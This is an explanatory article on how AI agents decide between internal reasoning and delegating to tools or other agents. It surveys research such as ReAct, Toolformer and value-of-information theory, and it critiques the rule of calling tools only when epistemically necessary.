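# When an AI agent should reason for itself and when it should use a tool or another agent

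## What the choice is and where it arises

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in steps, using a language model to produce each step. At every step, the model can rely on the knowledge it took from training and the text in front of it, which is called *internal reasoning*. It can also hand part of the work to a search engine, a calculator, a program that runs code, or another agent, which is called *delegation*. Without delegation, a model will sometimes invent a date or get a long multiplication wrong, but delegating everything spends time and money on questions the model could have answered at once.

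A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gains a great deal of knowledge from training on a huge body of text, but that knowledge is fixed when training ends. Newer or private information has to reach the model through its context, which is the text containing its instructions, the user's request and everything written since. The context window is the maximum length of that text.

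### The agent loop

A model can only produce text, so the software around it, called the harness, has to run any tools. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. If the reply contains a call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without a call, usually because it has finished. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the same cycle on its own servers and limits the number of rounds.

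Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the cycle down in a notation that shows where the choice sits. At step t the agent has a context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

the record of its observations o and its actions a so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) that assigns a probability to each possible next action. Normally the actions come from a set A of things the agent can do in its environment, such as searching Wikipedia for a name. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set to A ∪ L, with L standing for all of language. An action from L is a thought. It changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation; it only lengthens the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ). In this notation thinking and searching compete for the same slot, and each step goes to one or the other.

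Each step also uses up context. According to OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, even tool descriptions count against the context limit, and OpenAI charges for them as input. The company suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 tools. On long runs, Anthropic's software frees up context by summarizing the conversation once token use crosses a threshold.

### One tool call from start to finish

OpenAI's example is a question about the weather in Paris. Before the question arrives, the model's context holds a scaffold, the fixed text that surrounds every request. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) divides the scaffold into role instructions, tool schemas and a format template. The role instructions describe what sort of assistant the model should be. A schema gives a tool's name, purpose and inputs; here the tool is `get_weather` and its input is a location. The format template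 specifies what a call must look like. The template for the open Qwen3 models, in Qwen's *Key Concepts*, has a heading for the tools, followed by a statement that the model may call one or more of them to help with the query.

Then the user asks about Paris, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some of those tokens would begin an answer in prose. One is a marker that opens a tool call. Whichever token comes out, the rest of the reply tends to follow from it. (A model that writes out its reasoning first reaches the same fork when the reasoning ends.)

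How often a model calls a tool, and how well it scores, can depend heavily on how easily the system lets that marker through. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 6.7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to insert calls into its own text. With ordinary decoding, which starts a call only if the marker is the most likely token, the model called a tool on 40.3% of the statements with a missing fact in the T-REx dataset and 8.5% of the questions in WebQuestions. When a call could start whenever the marker was among the ten most likely tokens, those rates rose to 98.1% and 100%. Scores also rose, from 47.8 to 53.5 on T-REx and from 19.3 to 26.3 on WebQuestions. The strict setting's one advantage was that the model was somewhat selective about when to call a tool, which it was not under the looser setting. With strict decoding, it scored 44.3 on the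 T-REx items where it made no call, compared with 34.9 across all T-REx items with calls switched off.

In the Paris example, the model calls the tool by writing its name and the location. The format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* also includes an identifier, so that the harness can match each result to its call. The harness runs the function and gets back a line of text, such as a temperature of 25 and the unit C. It then runs the model a second time, on the tool definition, the question, the call and the result together, and the model writes that the weather in Paris today is 25C. The model receives the schema and the result but not the function's code, so it has no information about how the function produced the temperature. A call to another agent can take the same form, with instructions as the input and a report as the result.

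### Whether, to what, and in what words

That exchange contained three decisions: whether to call anything, which tool to call, and what to put in the request. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agents, also separates when to call, which tool to select and what parameters to give it. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), the harness for Gemma, Google's open model, has a field for each decision, and the model fills in true or false for whether it needs a tool, then a tool name, then an input. The experiments also include a mode that forbids tools and a mode that forces a call. The model still writes the input when a call is forced, so comparing that mode with free choice tests the decision to call, not the wording of the request.

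The choice is whether an agent should reason for itself or call a tool or another agent. Most tests of tool use don't measure this choice. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that established benchmarks such as ToolQA and API-Bank are built on the assumption that a tool is needed, and score only how well the model uses it.

The decisions affect each other, though. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled a sample of their agent's failures on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia passages. In 23% of those failures, the search had returned nothing useful. Searching may well have been the right choice, and the query or the search engine at fault. A model that words its queries badly gets less out of searching, so it has less reason to search.

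### Why a model might need help

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, When2Tool, around three reasons for needing a tool, with easy, medium and hard tasks for each.

The simplest reason to use a tool is the size of the problem. A model that can multiply 235 by 48 can use the same method for any two numbers, but it will almost certainly get a digit wrong when the numbers are in the trillions, and a calculator won't.

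Missing facts are a different problem. Nearly every model has learned the capital of France, but many haven't learned the date of an obscure treaty, and a model can produce a plausible year whether or not it has learned the right one. When2Tool uses invented events, such as an "Accord of Velmorath", for its hardest tasks because no training data can contain them.

A model can also understand a procedure completely and still be unable to carry it out. Predicting the output of `print(2+3)` takes one step. A harder task is to start from 27, halve the number when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and count the steps it takes to reach 1, which is 111. Each step is easy, but one mistake anywhere is likely to make the count wrong, whereas a computer can run the procedure as code in an instant.

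To check their grading of tasks as easy, medium or hard, Sun and colleagues had six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families answer everything without tools. On average, the models got 69.4% of the easy tasks right, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. On the easy tasks, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 37.0% right, while Qwen3-32B got 82.8%. So whether a task calls for a tool depends on which model is doing it. A model's *knowledge boundary* is the line between the tasks it can complete reliably by itself and those it can't. The largest of the six models had 70 billion parameters, which is far from the frontier of late 2026, and stronger models should do more of the arithmetic and code tracing unaided.

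For some tasks a stronger model makes no difference. Schick and colleagues asked questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago, which nobody can answer without knowing today's date. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 0.8% right, while Toolformer, about 25 times smaller but equipped with a calendar, got 27.3%. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) illustrates the general point with an agent that can see only one face of a Rubik's cube. However long it reasons about that face, it learns nothing about the stickers on the others. The paper also describes two related problems. Sometimes the agent has the evidence in a form that hides what matters and has to rearrange it, and sometimes the evidence doesn't exist until the agent runs a test, such as building a circuit to find out whether a material conducts electricity.

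Some actions require a tool. A model can draft an email by itself, but it needs a tool call to send the email, write a file or update a record. Anthropic's guide lists such side effects first among its reasons to use tools. Reasoning can only determine whether and when to take these actions. Liu and colleagues borrow two terms from cognitive science to distinguish them from information gathering. An *epistemic* action improves the information behind a later choice, and a *pragmatic* action changes the world toward the goal. The distinction also matters for mistakes, because a needless email can't be unsent, whereas a needless search wastes only a few seconds.

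### Two ways to choose wrongly

| | The agent delegates | The agent reasons alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside help would improve the result enough to justify its cost | Sound delegation: a calculator for a trillion-scale product | Under-delegation: writing out that product from memory |
| Outside help would not | Over-delegation: a web search for the capital of France | Sound internal reasoning: answering "Paris" |

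Papers also call over-delegation "tool overuse", "overacting" or "over-search", and under-delegation "tool bypass" or "under-search". The rows of the table depend on whether a call would improve the result, which is a stricter test than whether the model would fail alone. For example, searching for a date the model doesn't know is still a waste if the search engine has no page about it. A call is worth making only when its expected benefit outweighs the money, time and context it uses.

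A single run rarely shows where a decision belongs in the table, because that depends on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Sun and colleagues test this by making the model answer each task without tools and counting the tool as unnecessary if the answer is right. This method is simple, but it slightly overestimates the model's ability because it counts lucky guesses. Sometimes the task alone is enough to tell whether a tool was needed. Toolformer consulted its calendar on only 54.8% of those questions about dates, so it under-delegated on nearly half of them.

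### From scripted calls to chosen ones

In early systems, which Sang and colleagues call pipelines, engineers scripted the steps and left little of this choice to the model. In 2022 Yao and colleagues had the model make the choice in the text it generated, using a few worked examples in the prompt to get Google's PaLM-540B to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. They also tested a rule that sampled 21 answers by reasoning alone and turned to Wikipedia only if the most common answer had less than half the votes. On Fever, a fact-checking test, the rule scored 64.6%, against 60.4% for reasoning and voting alone and 60.9% for their search agent without the rule. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed the method's performance on tasks such as the text game AlfWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples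 and the test problems, not to the mixing of thought and action. In 2023 Schick and colleagues trained a model to make calls itself. They had a model propose calls inside ordinary web text, ran them, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict by a set margin, and trained the model on the resulting text. They did not consider the cost of a call when deciding which to keep. Developers have since trained the choice more directly, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Sang and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's K2 as examples, and o3 learned when and how to call tools as part of its reasoning.

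## When a call is worth its cost

A call is worth making when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than its cost. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, turn this into an inequality for a model that can either answer from memory or call a tool first. They start with the utility of a single answer. A right answer earns a reward R and a wrong one earns nothing. Either way the model pays λC, where C is the cost (in seconds, tokens or number of calls) and λ is the price of one unit of it:

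U = R · [1 if the answer is right, 0 if not] − λC

Nobody knows in advance whether the answer will be right, so the choice has to rest on averages. If P is the chance of a right answer, the expected utility is R·P − λC, and calling the tool is better when

R·P(tool) − λ·C(tool) > R·P(alone) − λ·C(alone).

Collecting the probabilities on one side and dividing by R gives the rule. The model should call if and only if

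P(tool) − P(alone) > (λ/R) × (C(tool) − C(alone)).

The left side is the gain in reliability, and the right side is the extra cost of the call divided by the value of a right answer, which puts it in the same unit as the gain. Suppose a right answer is worth 20 cents and a search costs one cent more than answering from memory. The scaled cost is 1/20, or 0.05, so searching pays if it yields more than one extra right answer for every twenty searches.

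| Case | P(alone) | P(tool) | Gain | Scaled cost | Call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half-remembered date | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 | 0.05 | Yes |
| A well-known fact, with a free search | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0 | No |
| A casual question | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 | 0.05 | No |
| The same odds, with 100 times as much at stake | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 | 0.0005 | Yes |

Searching for the well-known fact does harm, so it wouldn't be worth doing even if it required no resources. The gain is the same in the last two rows, so whether the call is worth making depends only on the stakes.

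High stakes often come from the harm a wrong answer does, which the formula so far leaves out. If a wrong answer does harm L, the expected utility becomes R·P − L·(1 − P) − λC. In the steps that follow, R + L replaces R, so the scaled cost shrinks as L grows. The last row could therefore describe a question about a drug dose, where a right answer has its usual value R but a wrong one does harm equal to 99R.

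The cost term is also a difference, the cost of making the call minus the cost of answering without it. A model that writes out a long multiplication may spend more on tokens than a calculator call would cost. The right side is then negative, so the call is worth making even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues use the inequality to explain why models call too often. If λ is zero, the right side is zero, and a gain of 0.0001 is enough to justify a call. A model trained with rewards for right answers and no penalty for calls is in that position, so calling often is sensible for it. But the missing penalty can't explain calls that make answers worse. Those happen because the model has to act on its own estimates of both probabilities, and it sometimes misjudges them.

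If a model's true chance of success is 0.90 alone and 0.95 with a tool, a call with a scaled cost of 0.10 isn't worth making. A model that estimates those chances at 0.60 and 1.00 will make the call anyway, expecting a gain of 0.40 before the cost, and will lose 0.05 overall. The opposite mistake can lose much more. A model whose true chance alone is 0.30, but which estimates it at 0.90, will skip the same tool and lose 0.55.

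### Information that can't change the answer

The inequality is a small case of an older theory. In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how much a firm bidding for a construction contract should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid. The most it should pay is the profit it can expect when it bids with that knowledge, minus the profit it can expect without. In general, for an action a and a piece of information i,

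value of information = E_i[ max_a E(U | a, i) ] − max_a E(U | a).

The first term is the value of the best action for each possible result, averaged over the results. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, treats tool calls this way.

Howard adds that information has value only through the decisions it changes. Suppose a model puts a 70% chance on 1763 as the year of a treaty and 30% on 1764. A reliable lookup is worth 0.30, all of it from the cases in which the model switches to 1764. If the user asked only for the century, the lookup is worth nothing, but an agent that searches whenever it is uncertain would still do it because it is just as unsure of the year.

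In Howard's theory, free information can never do harm, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore it. A language model can't reliably ignore search results once they are in its context, and a bad page can lead it away from a correct answer. So P(tool) has to be the success rate of this particular model with this tool, including the times when the result misleads it.

A simpler kind of rule uses only confidence. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input, perhaps leaving it to a person. Say the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, and the system's best guess is right with probability p. Guessing has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should decline when 1 − p is at least c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same condition as p ≤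 1 − c. If c is 0.10, the system answers only when it is more than 90% sure.

This is called the reject option, and it is equivalent to the tool-calling inequality with a helper that never errs. If the helper succeeds with probability q, the threshold drops from 1 − c to q − c. A model that is 80% sure and faces a scaled cost of 0.05 should call a search engine that would raise its chance of being right to 0.95, but not one that would raise it only to 0.82. Chow's rule is easy to apply because it needs only one number about the system itself, but a fixed threshold such as "search when less than 90% sure" suits only some combinations of tool, price and stakes.

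*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for agents that can ask the user a question. Its agent weighs the expected gain from asking against the user's effort in answering. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when answering took the user more effort.

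### Need, utility and affordability

*To Call or Not to Call* splits the choice to call a tool into need, utility and affordability, and measures them by running every task in three modes: no tool, a forced call and free choice. The scores without and with the tool, s(alone) and s(tool), are both between 0 and 1.

- *Need* is whether s(alone) falls short of an acceptable level.
- *Utility* is s(tool) − s(alone), which can be negative.
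- *Affordability* is whether the gain justifies the cost and, when calls are limited, which tasks should get them.

The runs with free choice then show whether the model calls on the tasks where the tool helps.

The acceptable level of accuracy depends on the task. A multiplication is either right or wrong. For open questions, such as a request for information about a person or product, GPT-4o splits the answer into claims and checks them on the web. The score is the share of claims that are correct, and the model needs help if it scores below about 0.9. An answer with no claims scores 0, the same as one whose claims are all false, so a model that responds only that it has no information also counts as needing help.

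No score can exceed 1, so the utility of a call can't exceed 1 − s(alone), the shortfall the model leaves when it works alone. A model that scores 0.95 alone has at most 0.05 to gain, and a call with a scaled cost of 0.06 is a waste however good the tool is. A model that scores 0.20 could gain as much as 0.80, or nothing if the tool doesn't supply what is missing. (The limit applies to the size of the shortfall. A model at 0.95 has no need by the 0.9 standard, and could still gain a little.)

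Need depends only on the model and the task, so judging it requires no knowledge of the tool. Utility also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. A model could in principle recognise that it has no date for the invented "Accord of Velmorath" without being able to predict whether a search would find one. A calculator is far more predictable because it always gives the same result for the same expression, but the model still has to turn the problem into the right expression.

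The framework also covers what the model appears to believe. The experimenters ask it whether it knows the answer or needs help, without mentioning tools, and treat the reply as its perceived need. When the model chooses to call a tool, they infer that it expected the tool to be useful. That inference is weaker, because a model may also call a tool out of habit or because its instructions encourage it.

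### Four questions and two calls

Suppose an agent has four questions, in this order, and may search only twice.

| Question | Score alone | Score with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The career of a village official with almost no web presence | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 2. The year a minor film came out | 0.55 | 0.90 | +0.35 |
| 3. The winner of last week's local election | 0.20 | 0.90 | +0.70 |
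| 4. The capital of France | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |

Without any searches, the agent can expect 1.82 right answers. The best use of two searches is on the film and the election, which raises the total to 2.87. Ranking the questions by need would send the searches to the official and the election, for a total of 2.57. This does worse because the model is least likely to answer the question about the official correctly on its own, but a search helps little. An agent that searched whenever it was unsure would use up its two searches on the official and the film and finish with 2.22. *To Call or Not to Call* scores models' own budgeting this way, counting only the first K calls a model makes, and compares the result with the K largest positive gains. Even with four searches allowed, the best policy would make only three, because searching for the capital of France makes a right answer less likely.

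A limit on calls has the same kind of effect as a cost per call. In the example, any scaled cost between 0.05 and 0.35 would select the same two questions as the limit of two. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves a similar result for systems that may decline to answer. A designer can put a cost on declining, cap the error rate among the answers given, or require the system to answer some minimum share of cases. All three lead to the same kind of policy, which declines cases whose expected error is above a threshold and may decide at random for cases exactly at the threshold. A designer can therefore set a limit instead of a cost when mistakes and calls have no common unit, as with a patient's health and a few seconds of delay.

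Their ranking uses expected error, which corresponds to need. The ranking works for tools only if the tool would do equally well on every question. Otherwise it can fail, as it does in question 1.

An agent that receives its questions one at a time can't rank them, but it can use its experience with similar questions to set a threshold, and search only when the expected gain is above it.

### The better of two outcomes

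*To Call or Not to Call* compares the models' choices with an "optimal" policy, which keeps the better score for each task from the runs with and without the tool. The paper describes this policy as an upper bound, and no agent could follow it without knowing both outcomes beforehand. Chance can push the bound above what an agent could achieve even if it judged the probabilities perfectly.

Counting the better of two attempts at each question, one with a tool and one without, can make tool choice look valuable even when the tool has no effect. Suppose the model has a 0.85 probability of answering correctly either way, and the attempts are independent. Both are wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.15, so the "optimal" policy scores about 0.98, almost 13 points more than always or never using the tool.

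On a task that asks for descriptions of 500 people, places and other entities, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with search on every question and 0.94 under the "optimal" policy. The model ran at temperature 1, so its answers vary from run to run. Luck probably matters less here than in the imagined case, because an obscure name is obscure on both attempts and the score is a share of claims, which should vary less than a single right-or-wrong mark. But some of the gap between 0.86 and 0.94 is likely luck, and one run per condition isn't enough to tell how much. The six open models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in their answers, although search results can still change.

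Repeated runs give a better estimate of the probabilities in the inequality. Zeng and colleagues ran questions without tools eight times each and, for a more precise estimate, 1,024 times. If a model gets a question right in 900 of 1,024 runs, its P(alone) for that question is about 0.88. One could estimate P(tool) the same way, choose the option that does better on average, and score that choice on fresh runs, which would remove the benefit of hindsight.

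### When thinking costs time too

Most agents face this choice many times in one task, and thinking uses tokens and time as well. Howard's theory has no place for that, because its ideal decision-maker has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald filled the gap with the *value of computation*. As *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes it, a computation c takes the agent from its present beliefs b to new beliefs b′. Its value is the expected improvement in the agent's best action, minus the cost:

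VOC(c, b) = E_b′[ max_a U(a | b′) ] − max_a U(a | b) − cost(c)

The agent should carry out the computation with the highest net value, and stop and act when none has a positive net value. This rule is close to Howard's formula, but it values a computation instead of a fact, and it lets the agent compare reasoning with calling a tool or another agent. Suppose an agent has a 0.60 chance of being right. More reasoning would raise that to 0.70, a net gain of 0.08 after subtracting 0.02 for the resources used. A search would raise it to 0.95, a net gain of 0.30 after subtracting 0.05, so the agent should search. If more reasoning would then add only 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 subtracted for it, the agent should answer.

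Comparing one step at a time can make an agent skip useful calls, though. Suppose a user asks which of two film directors was born first. One birth date barely helps, so the first search looks like a loss of 0.05. But both dates together raise the chance of a right answer from 0.50 to 0.95 for a cost of 0.10. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in *Selecting Computations*, for programs that simulate possible moves before choosing one. They point out that looking only one step ahead tends to end the search too early, and they proved that it never continues the search when the best policy would stop. An agent that applies the inequality to each call separately will therefore make too few calls on questions that need several, even if all its probabilities are correct.

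Hay and colleagues also proved that if each step of deliberation reduces utility by c, the average number of steps under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. An agent that is right 70% of the time and loses 0.05 per step should take at most 0.30/0.05, or six, steps on average. A single run can take longer. In one of their examples, the evidence keeps cancelling out, and another sample is still worth taking however many the agent has already taken.

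*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) multiplies the final reward by a factor γ, below 1, for each step. With a single search available, the agent should search when γ·P(tool) is at least P(alone). A discount suits delays, because a late answer is worth less, while a fixed deduction suits a fee for each call. The two methods can lead to different decisions when the agent is unlikely to succeed even with a search. If a search would raise the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.03, a fixed deduction of 0.05 would outweigh the gain. With γ = 0.95 the search is worthwhile, at 0.0285 against 0.01, because the discount removes only 5% of an already small expected reward.

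Their simplest test is a guessing problem with one prize hidden in one of several boxes. The agent can check a box or commit to one and take what is in it. The prize is worth 1, and each check multiplies that reward by a discount γ. In programming, checking is like writing a test for a suspected bug, and committing is like going straight to the fix. Suppose three boxes have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of holding the prize, and γ is 0.8. Committing to the likeliest box is worth 0.50 on average. Checking that box first finds the prize half the time, for a reward of 0.80. Otherwise, a second check shows which of the other two boxes holds it, for a reward of 0.64. The average is 0.72, so the agent should check first.

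At γ = 0.6 the same plan is worth only 0.48, so the agent should commit. Ding and colleagues give a simpler rule: commit if the likeliest box has a chance above γ, and otherwise check it. Here that rule would wrongly recommend a check, since the likeliest box's chance is 0.5, which is below 0.6. The rule works for two boxes, where one check removes all doubt, but with three or more, a failed check can leave doubt that takes further checks to resolve.

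Real tasks are too complicated for such calculations, so designers use rougher scores. In *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), a controller rates each possible next step by its estimated gain, minus weighted penalties for cost, uncertainty and redundancy. The operator sets the weights and might raise the cost weight for a service that has to respond quickly. The redundancy penalty discourages an agent from repeating a search, which would use as many resources as the first one and probably wouldn't change the answer.

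Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, include the risk of doing something irreversible. They value a step a, taken in state x, as

Q(x, a) = P(success) − λ · cost − η · P(critical error),

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization, and η sets how heavily it counts. The agent can ask the user, look something up, make a change it can undo or make one it can't. To compare these options, they copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, forced each permitted kind of step in a separate copy, and let the same model, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, finish the task from there.

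They ran each branch only once, and showed that rankings learned from single runs can be wrong about which option is better on average. Suppose that sending an email without checking the address gains 0.1 in eight cases out of ten by saving time, but loses 0.9 in the other two because the email goes to the wrong person. Skipping the check would look better in most single runs, but it loses 0.1 on average.

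## The view that tools should be used only when necessary

The cost-benefit inequality can favour a call even when the model would probably have been right without one. Wang, Qian and colleagues argue for a stricter rule in *Toward a Theory of Agents as Tool-Use Decision-Makers*, first posted in June 2025. They published a revised version, *Agents Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary* (2026), at the machine-learning conference ICML. Under their rule, an agent turns to outside help only when it is *epistemically necessary*, which the conference abstract defines as being unable to complete the task reliably by reasoning over the current context. They argue that needless calls waste resources and also stop a model's own ability from growing. If the second claim is true, counting only seconds and tokens leaves out an important loss.

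### Reasoning as a kind of tool

The argument starts from the idea that thinking and acting do the same job. Yao and colleagues had already put both into one set of actions. Wang and colleagues go further and call both tools, because each can bring the agent closer to the knowledge it needs. Their internal tools include step-by-step reasoning, reflection and breaking a problem into parts. Their external tools include searching the web, clicking a button and moving a robot to another room. The 2026 version separates the two by where the information comes from. An internal tool's output is oₜ = f_m(τₜ, aₜ), where f_m is the model, τₜ is the history so far and aₜ is the action. An external tool's output comes from the world, and using the tool may also change the world.

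The comparison works well for arithmetic but less well for missing facts. Two numbers determine their product, so a model can find it by working through the steps or by calling a calculator. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as last week's election result. Wang and colleagues accept that some tasks need a minimum of outside information however long the model thinks.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) disputes the other half of the comparison, that calls bring knowledge. A call changes what is in the agent's context, but that alone gives the agent no better reason to believe anything. Suppose an agent asks a second language model whether a company can pay its debts, and the second model has never seen the company's accounts. The reply looks like evidence because it arrives as a tool result, but it is only another guess. The paper also holds that when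 a model generates a better argument, the agent has no better reason to believe the conclusion unless it has observed something new. That goes too far for multiplication, where one finds the answer by working through the steps, but the point about tools is sound.

### What a model can solve alone

In the first version, Wang and colleagues defined the knowledge boundary in terms of facts. W is everything there is to know, K_int(m, t) is the part that model m knows at time t, and K_ext(m, t) = W \ K_int(m, t) is the rest. The boundary lies between K_int and K_ext. For simplicity, they assumed that everything on both sides is accurate, so the definition doesn't cover false beliefs, such as a date that a model confidently misremembers.

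The later version defines the boundary by tasks instead of facts. The *internal task set* contains the tasks a model can complete by reasoning alone, and the boundary separates these from the other tasks that can be solved in the model's environment. This is an improvement because it also covers tasks like the 111-step count, which a model can fail even when it has all the relevant facts.

Because the boundary differs between models, it is hard to write one set of training examples for several of them. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues suggest training the models to call tools on tasks that none of them can do alone. This is easier to scale but less precise in specialised fields.

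An agent can't inspect its own internal task set, so it has to rely on an estimate, p, of its chance of completing the task by reasoning alone. The rule for each step is then

reason internally if p ≥ α, and call a tool if p < α,

where α is a threshold that depends on the agent's policy. Formally this is Chow's rule for declining to answer, with α in place of 1 − c.

The estimate can change during a task. With α at 0.80, a model that starts at 0.40 should search. If the page it finds raises the estimate to 0.92, the model should stop searching and answer. Wang and colleagues state more generally that added context tends to move more tasks inside the boundary, provided it is relevant and doesn't mislead the model.

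On questions that need several calls, this rule has an advantage over applying the cost-benefit inequality one call at a time. With the two film directors, for example, it keeps the agent searching until it has both birth dates. But the rule has no condition for giving up, which is a weakness when the information doesn't exist. An agent looking for the career of a village official with no web presence will stay below 0.80 after every search and keep searching.

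### Two cases where the rules disagree

The threshold rule depends only on the model's chance of success, not on the tool's reliability, the price of the call or the stakes. With α fixed at 0.80, it can lead the model to call a tool when it shouldn't or to skip a call it should make.

| Case | P(alone) | P(tool) | Threshold rule | Cost-benefit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question on which most web pages are wrong | 0.70 | 0.55 | Search | Answer alone |
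| Deleting a folder that probably holds only temporary files | 0.97 | 0.999 | Delete at once | List the files first |

The model is unreliable on the first question, but searching makes it worse, so the threshold rule lowers its accuracy by 0.15 and adds the price of the search. Bad search results also lower accuracy in practice. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) forced a 7-billion-parameter model to call a tool on 200 questions it could answer from memory. The model got 85.5% right with a working search engine and 79.5% when they replaced the results with a passage from a different question.

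Merely offering a model a tool can lower its accuracy. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, a tool for cropping and enlarging part of a picture. Before any training with the tool, the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% without the tool and 42.2% with it. When the model could read the tool's description but not use the tool, accuracy was 42.6%, so most of the loss came from the description alone. A rule about when to call the tool can't prevent that part of the loss, because it occurs before the model makes a call.

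In the second case, suppose a right decision about the folder adds 1 unit of value, deleting someone's work subtracts 200, and listing the files subtracts 0.01. Deleting at once has an expected value of 0.97 − 0.03 × 200, or −5.03. Listing the files first raises it to 0.999 − 0.001 × 200 − 0.01, or about 0.79. The check therefore adds almost six units, even though the model is well above the threshold.

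Wang and colleagues can reply that 97% isn't "reliable" when so much is at stake, and that α should be higher. Raising it to 0.98 would make the agent list the files, but it would also make the agent search on every casual question that it has a 97% chance of getting right, where a search isn't worthwhile. For α to give the right decision every time, it would have to equal P(tool) minus the scaled extra cost, which is the cost-benefit inequality. An agent that can calculate this for each question already knows how good the tool is and how bad a mistake would be, so it doesn't need the idea of necessity.

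The abstract of the conference version describes the criterion as a complement to decision-theoretic models. One interpretation is that it serves as a default for agents that can't estimate the tool's reliability or how bad an error would be. A fixed α may work nearly as well as the full calculation when a harness has one dependable search engine and its questions are about equally important.

Another objection is that people often use outside help for things they could do in their heads. Someone choosing between two contracts, for example, may put them side by side even though they could compare them from memory. Liu and colleagues take their notion of epistemic action from the cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio, who included actions that make information easier to use as well as actions that uncover it. Liu and colleagues would have an agent ask whether its evidence is ready for the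 decision, which permits a lot of checking that isn't strictly necessary.

### Epistemic effort

Wang and colleagues support their rule with a claim about effort. A policy π that solves task q with model m spends some effort on reasoning, E_int, and some on outside calls, E_ext. They define E\* as the infimum of the total, meaning the lowest level that successful policies can reach or approach. It follows that

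E_int + E_ext ≥ E\*(q, m)

for every successful policy. They conclude that tools only move effort from one place to another and never remove it.

The inequality is true only because E\* is defined as the lowest possible total, so no total can be below it. It doesn't follow that one unit less of reasoning requires one unit more of tool use. Suppose a model can multiply two large numbers either by writing out 400 tokens of working or by writing a 40-token call to a calculator. If those are the only two methods and tokens measure effort, E\* is 40. Both methods satisfy the inequality, but the call uses 360 fewer tokens. The calculator's own work is so small that counting it still leaves the total about 90% lower.

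One could keep the total fixed by measuring effort as the amount of uncertainty the agent has to remove, which is the same whether it works out the product itself or uses a calculator. But effort in this sense doesn't measure time or computation, so the fixed total gives the agent no reason to prefer doing the multiplication itself when a calculator can do it in a fraction of a second.

In the 2026 version, Wang and colleagues add prices. The best combinations of reasoning and calling now lie on the line

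β · E_int + E_ext = E\*, with β = c_int/c_ext,

where c_int and c_ext are the costs of a unit of reasoning and a unit of outside interaction. They treat every point on this line as an ideal way to do a task that the model could solve alone, and leave the choice between them to preferences about speed, safety and so on. They also accept that handing over the whole task can be rational when reasoning is expensive, as it is for a small model that needs a very long chain of thought. Their complaint is about agents that delegate out of habit.

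That concession is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with "only when necessary", since it lets a model call a calculator for a sum it could finish alone. Multiplying both sides of the line's equation by c_ext gives c_int · E_int + c_ext · E_ext = c_ext · E\*, so every point on the line uses the same total resources. The line therefore can't show when delegating is better than reasoning. Finding that out requires measuring the resources each uses on the task in question.

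The framework also sorts agents' behaviour into four patterns.

| Reasoning | Tool use | Wang and colleagues' assessment | Where it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Brute-force exploration, often correct but slow and costly | A long research question |
| Low | High | Over-delegation, which makes the model dependent on tools | A weak model, or a task that is mostly looking things up |
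| High | Low | Overthinking, with a risk of consistent but false answers | Work without a network connection |
| Low | Low | The target | Tasks within easy reach; on harder ones the agent may stop too soon |

Wang and colleagues mention the qualifications in the last three rows. They don't discuss the research question, which seems a clear exception because it can need both a lot of searching and a lot of thought. "High" and "low" therefore have meaning only relative to what the task requires, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe this directly.

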